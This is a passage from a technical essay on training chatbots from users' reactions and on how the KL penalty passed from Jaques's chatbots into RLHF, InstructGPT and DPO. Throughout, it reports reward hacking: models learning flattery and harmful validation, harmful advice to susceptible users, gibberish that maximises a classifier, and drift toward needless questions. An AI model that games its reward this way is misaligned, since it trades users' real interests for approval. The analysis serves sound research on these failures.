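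Praise is also the less trustworthy of the two. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* finds that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Training on whether feedback was positive or negative, without using its content, had mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 and another's hardly changed. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) avoids the problem by extracting only concrete suggestions and ignoring users who just say they are satisfied, so a model would learn nothing from a message such as "very sweet".

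Jin and colleagues used users' corrections to create pairs of answers. When a user asked for a change, the model rewrote its answer, and training then made the rewrite more likely than the original. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the trained model to the original Llama 3.1 in 73% of comparisons.

Much of that gain probably didn't come from users' corrections. In automatic comparisons with ChatGPT's answers, the original model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without feedback raised this to 46.3%, and using the feedback raised it to 52.0%. Filtering out poor rewrites with a separate reward model mattered even more, since without it an overall gain of 23.4 points shrank to 2.5.

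Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewrite nor a reward model. They run the same model twice on its own answer, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Each word *y* in the answer then gets a score of

A = ln π(y | x, o) − ln π(y | x),

where *x* is the conversation up to that word and *o* is the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for only "YES" or "NO", gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05. Its score is then ln(0.05/0.6), or −2.5, and training makes the comma less likely.

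If the user instead moves on to an unrelated question, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. The 2019 sentiment reward, by contrast, counted any cheerful message.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model won 51.9% of comparisons on a general benchmark, up from 49.3%, and followed instructions slightly better. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and performance on hard prompts fell a little. These benchmarks don't measure flattery, and the method could teach the model to flatter a user who asks for it. The model largely adapted to a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers after 50 exchanges, and it might adapt just as quickly to someone who wants constant agreement. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless requests from attempts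 to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on about 186,000 WildChat replies, labelled by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. On a test that compares correct answers with wrong ones presented more attractively, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. This is encouraging, since flattery is also a matter of presentation, but the test used fixed answers, whereas a chatbot in training can find new ways to raise its score from the reward model. Peng and colleagues also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval, which could reward a chatbot for prolonging the conversation.

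Peng and colleagues' results show that a few bad labels can matter a lot. People often complain when an assistant refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. The researchers corrected the labels in 572 such cases, which raised the share of test cases where the reward model favored justified refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the assistant should help, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

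None of these studies tested whether live users would push the trained models toward flattery. The closest to a live test comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding agent on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, users kept 2.3% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

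Composer also drifted toward asking questions, because its reward penalized bad edits but not missing ones. It learned to ask for clarification whenever an edit was risky, not to prolong the conversation. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. This is good evidence that a company can train on live reactions and correct the drift if it watches for it. This is easier with code, though, because the company can measure whether an edit stays in the project. There is no comparable measure of whether a companion chatbot's compliment helped the user.

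| Source | Signal | Method | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Reinforcement learning with helpfulness and safety rewards | More hearts, cheer and goodbyes; fewer questions |
| OpenAI | Thumbs up and down | One of several changes to GPT-4o | Flattery and harmful validation; update withdrawn |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Repeated training on good and bad replies | Harmful advice aimed at susceptible users |
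| Jin and colleagues | Written corrections | Training on pairs of answers | Better personalization and instruction following |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Next message | Comparing word probabilities with and without it | Small gains on most benchmarks |
| Peng and colleagues | Satisfaction in the next message | Learned reward model | Less swayed by style; sensitive to wrong labels on refusals |
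| Jackson and colleagues | Kept edits and dissatisfied messages | Frequent retraining on live use | More edits kept; drift toward questions, later corrected |

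## From KL-control to the KL penalty in RLHF

The 2019 chatbots and Meta's assistant trained on users' heart reactions both had a KL penalty to keep them close to their original models. OpenAI's work on RLHF connects the two. Its researchers adopted the penalty in September 2019, citing Jaques and colleagues, but took little else from the chatbot project.

### Two formulas for one objective

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. Paid labelers picked the best of four outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to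 produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a KL constraint to stop the model from drifting too far from the pretrained one, "following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)". The 2017 paper is *Sequence Tutor*, the work on melodies and molecules. The 2019 paper is the chatbot preprint, which came out about three months before *Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

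Let π be the trained policy. Both groups maximize an average over the outputs *y* that π writes in response to an input *x*:

- Jaques and colleagues: r(x, y)/c − log(π(y|x)/p(y|x))
- Ziegler and colleagues: r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The frozen pretrained model is *p* in the first formula and ρ in the second. Multiplying the first formula by *c* gives the second, with β = *c*. A positive multiplier doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the two objectives have the same solution. In the earlier example with three possible replies to a user who had a long day, the same policy is best under both formulas when *c* = 2, scoring about 0.4 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

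The match is exact for whole replies, but training the chatbots with a discount of 0.5 per word weakened it. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a discount of 1, so their training followed the published formula more closely than the chatbots' training did.

The chatbots had *c* = 2, while OpenAI set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A smaller coefficient means a weaker penalty, so OpenAI's penalty was 20 to 70 times weaker if the rewards had the same scale, but the scale of the chatbots' rewards is unknown. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled OpenAI's rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs. With β at 0.1, the best policy would therefore multiply the odds of a summary by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of extra reward.

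### What the penalty was for at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, which keeps the outputs varied. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. In the two style tasks, it was also part of the task's definition, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

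Jaques and colleagues had given close equivalents of the first two, but the second arguably fits OpenAI's method better than theirs. In the simplest version of OpenAI's method, labelers rated only outputs from the original model, so staying near that model meant staying near the text they had rated. The chatbots' prior, by contrast, overlapped only partly with their conversation log.

A fixed β proved awkward because training runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the original model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it:

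e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the target is 10 nats and the current divergence is 15, *e* would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9 nats, *e* is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Even at the maximum rate of 2% per update, β takes 35 updates to double. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token over a 24-token continuation.

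To measure how much reward they gave up by staying close to the original model, they replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and rewarded a smaller GPT-2 for text the classifier rated as positive. Because the reward was known, they could estimate the highest possible reward at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. After two million continuations, the trained policies were still well short of the optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. At large divergences they could no longer estimate the optimum this way, because the original model hardly ever writes the high-reward continuations that would get most of the weight.

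They also trained the model with no penalty. Given three unrelated openings from novels, it continued each with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier assigned such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding an entropy bonus without the rest of the penalty made the gibberish more varied ("Love this ride instantly tightly") but no more sensible.

That result helps separate the effects of the two parts of the KL term. An entropy bonus alone keeps −log π and drops log p. The melody experiments had kept log p and dropped −log π, and listeners liked the results just as well. In both cases log p seems to have accounted for most of the benefit.

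A coding error accidentally tested the penalty's effect. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty pulling toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent even though the model was being trained toward the wrong goal.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

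A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used the same formula and cited the chatbot preprint for it. They penalized divergence from a frozen model that they had first trained to imitate summaries people wrote, rather than from the raw pretrained model. They kept OpenAI's first two reasons for the penalty but not the third, presumably because their labelers judged the whole summary, including its coherence.

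In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers said they followed Stiennon and colleagues in the reinforcement learning step and added a penalty at each token to limit over-optimization of the reward model, but they gave no citation for the penalty. They mentioned the chatbot preprint only in their survey of related work, among several projects that had influenced OpenAI's earlier research.

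Even with the KL penalty, training had made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, so Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This greatly reduced the declines in performance. The KL penalty was a less direct way to prevent them, because it kept the model close to the version trained on contractors' answers rather than to GPT-3 itself.

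### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also cites *Sequence Tutor* and the 2020 chatbot paper for the objective. It introduces DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy, π = ρ exp(r/β)/Z, which the paper credits to other work, going back to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control.

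Their step was to solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. In the three-reply example with β at 2, training raised the probability of "oh no! tell me everything" from 0.05 to 0.25 and lowered that of "i see" from 0.70 to 0.47. The difference in reward is therefore 2 × [ln(0.25/0.05) − ln(0.47/0.70)], or about 4, which matches the original table. Anyone with the probabilities from before and after training can recover how much better one reply scores than another.

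With σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) again giving the chance that people prefer an answer with a lead of *d* points, DPO minimizes, for a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*,

−log σ(β log[π(w|x)/ρ(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/ρ(l|x)]).

DPO trains the language model so that the differences in reward implied by its probabilities fit people's choices. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary RLHF.

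| Work | Frozen model | Human data | Cited for the KL objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, further trained on books for the style tasks | Best of four outputs | *Sequence Tutor* and the 2019 chatbot preprint |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Model trained on people's summaries | Better of two summaries | The 2019 chatbot preprint |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 trained on contractors' answers | Rankings of four to nine outputs | No citation at the penalty |
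| Rafailov and colleagues | Usually a model trained on example answers | Better of two answers | *Sequence Tutor* and the 2020 chatbot paper |

The penalty remains common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of RLHF, needed because a policy trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

### What did not carry over

OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead of offline Q-learning. In PPO, the model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely while limiting the size of each update. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs per run, far more than the chatbots' log contained. This method doesn't require estimating the value of words nobody tried, but the reward model has to estimate scores for text unlike anything its labelers saw.

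Learning from a fixed dataset has since returned through DPO, though DPO learns from pairs of answers and estimates no Q-values.

The second change was from handwritten rewards to learned ones. Ziegler and colleagues tested this change by comparing a model trained on 5,000 human choices of the most cheerful continuation with one trained on the Amazon review classifier. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. This suggests that an off-the-shelf sentiment score is a poor substitute for asking people, even when the goal is only cheerful text. However, the labelers came from the same service that supplied the training choices, which favoured the model trained on those choices.

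Learned rewards caused a different kind of drift. The summarization models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that OpenAI had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers could check them quickly.

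The third change was that comparisons by paid contractors replaced users' reactions as the source of feedback. A contractor who ranks four answers isn't part of the conversation and has no reason to thank the bot or keep it talking. Jaques told the podcast TalkRL after ChatGPT's release that she would still bet on signals that arise during ordinary use, since they cost nothing extra to collect. She suggested looking at how often people rephrase a prompt before they get what they want.

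In the interview, Jaques also gave details missing from the chatbot papers. As she remembered it, the group spread rewards for a whole sentence equally over its tokens but discounted the conversation-length reward. She said the discounted rewards were very difficult to optimize.

### How much credit the chatbot work deserves

The documents support the claim that OpenAI's penalty on divergence from a frozen pretrained model had a direct precedent in the work of Jaques and colleagues, and that InstructGPT inherited the penalty from OpenAI's earlier papers. The formulas match, the work of Jaques and colleagues came first, and OpenAI's researchers cited it as a precedent. It is unclear from the citation whether they would have arrived at the penalty anyway, but they may well have, since similar ideas were common in reinforcement learning by then.

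Jaques and colleagues took KL-control from older work in control theory. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), they claimed to be the first to use these methods to improve a pretrained neural network that generates sequences, as RLHF does. In their 2019 preprint, the novelty they claimed was using KL-control to make offline learning work. OpenAI did not need offline learning, so most of the credit for the penalty belongs to *Sequence Tutor*. The chatbots showed that the penalty could be applied to conversation and to rewards from people.

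An earlier algorithm also doesn't deserve credit for the penalty just because it has a KL term. TRPO, a 2015 predecessor of PPO, limits the divergence between the policies before and after an update, and one version of PPO penalizes the same quantity. If a policy raises the probability of "happy" from 0.5 to 0.9 in 22 equal steps, measured in log-odds, each step has a divergence of about 0.001 nats, and the steps add up to about 0.02. The final policy is still 0.37 nats from the original. A limit on each step would barely restrict this change, whereas a penalty tied to the original model would apply to the full 0.37 nats. However, PPO's designers had already proposed adjusting a KL coefficient toward a target, so the idea behind OpenAI's controller comes from PPO, even though the penalty itself does not.

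The chatbot project has a much weaker claim to RLHF as a whole. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with a reward model learned from people's comparisons. In his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls a mid-2017 prototype with a language model, which didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019. OpenAI was therefore trying to train language models on human preferences two years before the chatbot preprint. The essay doesn't mention Jaques or the KL penalty, but the omission means little because the essay is a short account of Christiano's own involvement.

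RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* credits the 2017 paper with applying KL-control to "dialogue agents", but the paper applied it to networks that generated melodies and molecules.

Jaques's own account is close to what the documents show. In the TalkRL interview, she said that RLHF still uses the technique from *Sequence Tutor* and that it turned out to be important. When the host suggested that her 2019 chatbots were "really RLHF", she replied that there were key differences. OpenAI's reward model came from its earlier work on preferences, while her project had no such model and applied each rating or reaction only to the reply that had received it. She thought OpenAI's approach probably scaled better, because a reward model can score as many new outputs as training needs.

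## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The usual argument for a KL penalty has two premises and a conclusion:

- Text that is likely under the pretrained model is fluent.
- The reward is most accurate for text of that kind.
- A model that stays close to the pretrained one therefore can't do much to exploit the reward's errors.

The premise about fluency mostly holds. The premise about accuracy is reasonable for a reward model trained on comparisons of the original model's outputs, as OpenAI's was in 2019. But it fails for many rewards based on users' reactions, and the conclusion fails for those rewards too.

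### The penalty protects fluency

A KL penalty seems to help keep a chatbot's language fluent. The KL-control chatbots answered in grammatical sentences where Batch Q wrote garbled questions, and OpenAI's GPT-2 produced "These These These" when trained without a penalty. The 2020 chatbot trial is weaker evidence, since people rated KL-control Q about as fluent as Batch Q and well below the baseline.

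In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated how strongly a KL penalty discourages gibberish. They ran an automated search for strings of tokens that would score highly with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best string was extremely improbable under Llama 2's chat model. Using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The gain in reward would exceed the penalty only if β, the penalty's weight, were below about 0.002.

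### Some errors lie close to the prior

People may react warmly to a reply that didn't help them, such as "have a great day". This is a source of error in rewards based on users' reactions, and it doesn't shrink as replies become more ordinary.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for the resulting drift. Suppose that a share *p* of the prior's replies have some feature, such as a compliment. The best policy under the penalty changes that share by

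p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the prior's replies with the feature, m₀ is the average over those without it, and *Z* is the average over all replies.

In the earlier example, compliments made up 5% of replies and earned 2 extra units of reward, with β (there called *c*) at 2. Then m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and *Z* is 1.09, so the share of compliments rises by 7.5 points to 12.5%. A penalty ten times stronger cuts the rise to half a point. No penalty of any strength makes compliments rarer than they were before training.

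The paper also tests how often real reward models favor the wrong behavior. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. These rewards came from people's comparisons and the behavior was false agreement, but the formula applies equally to compliments.

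### How little divergence a change in behavior needs

Best-of-N sampling can move a model only a limited distance. Rank every reply the model might write by its reward, and let *u* be the share that score no higher than a given reply. Choosing the best of N candidates makes that reply N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected replies gives a divergence of

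ln N − (N − 1)/N nats,

or less if replies can tie. The last column of the table assumes a feature that 5% of candidates have and that always wins.

| Candidates (N) | Maximum divergence per reply | Share of selected replies with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 19% |
| 20 | 2.05 nats | 64% |

Chai's app usually chose among four candidate replies, which was enough to make conversations substantially longer. The BlenderBot experiments used 20 candidates, which limits the KL divergence to 2.05 nats. Within that limit, BlenderBot was far more controversial when the classifier rewarded any answer from the user than when it rewarded joyful answers. OpenAI's target for cheerful text was 10 nats, which best-of-N sampling would reach only with about 60,000 candidates.

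These figures don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a limit of 2 nats would restrict it more. They also warned that small, well-targeted changes could alter a model's behavior substantially with little KL divergence. The goodbyes of Meta's assistant, which trained under a KL penalty, show how little such a change can require. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires less than 0.02 nats per reply if nothing else changes.

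### The reward as evidence

Control theorists had already linked KL-penalized reinforcement learning to Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply that link to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would lead the model to write only the highest-scoring reply. The penalty instead trains the model to match, as closely as it can, the prior updated by the reward.

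A model trained with a KL penalty can fail because its target is wrong or because it approximates the target badly. Better training helps only with bad approximation. If the reward is biased, better training brings the model closer to the wrong target.

If the reward overrates compliments by an amount *b*, their odds relative to other replies rise by a factor of exp(b/β), whatever their prior probability. The chatbot will therefore overuse compliments that were already common, while rare ones stay rare.

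Bayes' rule also requires counting each piece of evidence only once. A developer who treats the trained model as the new prior and trains again on the same reward counts the bias twice. Compliments would rise from 5% of replies to 12.5% after one round, 28% after two and 51% after three, even with a KL penalty in every round.

### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of them.

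The imitation's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves, with *a* and *b* fitted to the data:

- Best-of-N sampling: d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

With best-of-N sampling, the gold score is highest at d = a/(2b), and optimizing further makes the replies worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

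In reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with a KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made the model stop at a lower divergence, much as ending training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people really want and that their experiment doesn't capture this difference, which is the error that matters most for user rewards. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so the only possible errors were those of the model trained to imitate it. An equivalent experiment with Meta's assistant would treat hearts as the goal and measure how well a classifier predicts them. A chatbot could therefore be getting worse for its users while its score on such a curve is still rising.

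The problem can appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for DPO and related methods. It also finds that models with a smaller KL budget rely more on simple features, such as answer length. If that holds for user rewards, a tight penalty could favour stock pleasantries over more thoughtful ways to please people.

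### Rare replies with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues studied a more extreme failure. They treated the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the prior and being no more useful than it.

Suppose the chance of an error of at least *t* is 1/t³. Replies with an error of 1,000 or more then have a prior probability of one in a billion. A policy that uses them 1% of the time gains at least 10 units of average reward, with a KL divergence from the prior of 0.15 nats. A policy that uses replies with an error of 100,000 once in 10,000 times achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.002 nats. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the first policy would have a divergence of 9.9 nats.

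"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the KL penalty works as hoped, and relaxing it makes the model more and more useful. The two public reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, though the result for one of them on random text was somewhat ambiguous. But the paper doubts that real errors are independent of usefulness, and concludes that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

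A bounded reward rules out this extreme failure. Hearts and votes are bounded because a reply either gets one or doesn't. A weighted average of emoji probabilities is bounded too. The 2019 counts of laughs, words and turns had no upper limit in their published definitions, so one user who typed "ha" two hundred times or chatted for hours could have given a few replies enormous rewards. Capping those counts would be easy, but it would do little about compliments, which cause trouble by earning modest rewards very often.

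### Why some reasoning models train without the penalty

Much recent work on reasoning models has dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it for training on mathematics, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The trained model scored 50% on a 2024 competition exam, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model trained for twice as many steps, but the published breakdown of the improvement doesn't test the removal of the penalty separately. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also trains without the penalty.

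DAPO's removal of the KL penalty is a poor precedent for training on users' reactions. DAPO's main reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model couldn't earn it by charming users. DAPO also contrasts its setting with RLHF, where staying near the initial model is part of the aim.

The penalty still has supporters among people who train reasoning models:

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.
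- In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse, and it did less well on general benchmarks.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but resets the reference model when the KL term starts to dominate training.

Resetting is fairly safe when software can check the answers, but with a biased user reward it would compound the bias, as in the three rounds of compliments above.

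A model trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move far from the original. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with no KL term. Reinforcement learning left the models' older skills nearly intact, while imitating example answers weakened them. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52.

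Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning from the model's own outputs, which keeps each update close to what the model already does. The 2019 chatbots lacked this protection because they learned from other bots' logged outputs, which may be one reason the penalty made such a visible difference to them. But OpenAI's GPT-2 did learn from its own outputs, and without a penalty it still ended up producing gibberish.

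### What the penalty misses about variety

The penalty is averaged over what the trained model writes, so it increases little when the model stops writing certain kinds of reply. If 10% of the pretrained model's replies contain a follow-up question and training eliminates all such replies, the divergence can be as low as 0.11 nats. This helps explain how the KL-control chatbots could lose so much diversity, and how Meta's assistant could lose half its follow-up questions.

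The loss would show up much more strongly if the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, averaging over what the original model writes. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions and found that raising β sharply reduced the usual divergence, while the reverse divergence fell much more slowly and stayed large. Switching directions may not be enough, though, since *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither direction preserves a variety of reasoning strategies.

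Several proposals change the objective instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for an outcome by how often the model produces it. A chatbot would then receive less reward for each compliment as compliments became more common. This would limit the reward for thanks, which otherwise has no natural limit. But someone would have to decide which replies count as the same outcome.

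*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that let a developer specify the target distribution directly, for example by requiring half of all generated texts to mention women. A developer could use them to set the share of replies that contain compliments. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the models only on answers that software has verified as correct, which is of little help with a chat about someone's day because there is no correct answer to verify.

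### Tuning, extra objectives and fresh data

A defender of the penalty can fairly say that developers have other tools to use with it, starting with the choice of β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer some guidance. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL budget in nats. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times more comparisons would justify about 4.6 extra nats. They tested how the improvement depends on *M* with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted well.

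According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the same penalty weight β can give different results depending on how the software estimates the divergence and where it applies the penalty. A more basic limitation is that the penalty doesn't distinguish between sources of reward. If a useful answer and an empty compliment earn the same extra reward, the odds of both rise by the same factor at any given β.

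Adding another objective can separate the two. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest correction that stops an unwanted behavior from becoming more common. It subtracts

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every reply with that behavior, or nothing if λ is negative. In the compliment example, λ is 2, exactly the excess reward, and compliments stay at 5%. The correction needs a reliable detector, however, and a model could learn forms of praise that the detector misses. The paper proves the result but doesn't train a model with it. Meta's assistant had extra objectives too, for helpfulness and safety, and neither prevented the misplaced goodbyes.

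Developers can also collect new judgments as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. Retraining corrects a reward model that no longer predicts what its judges prefer. It doesn't help if the judges' reactions are the problem, because people who thank a bot for empty compliments will probably do so again in the next round.

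New data from the same users may even be unusually biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters do, because they often hold the mistaken beliefs expressed in those prompts. The paper's experiments do not test this. If it is true, it applies to every reward in the chatbot project that came from users, since the person reacting to a reply always wrote the message before it. Asking outsiders to judge a sample of the same conversations would test the conjecture directly.
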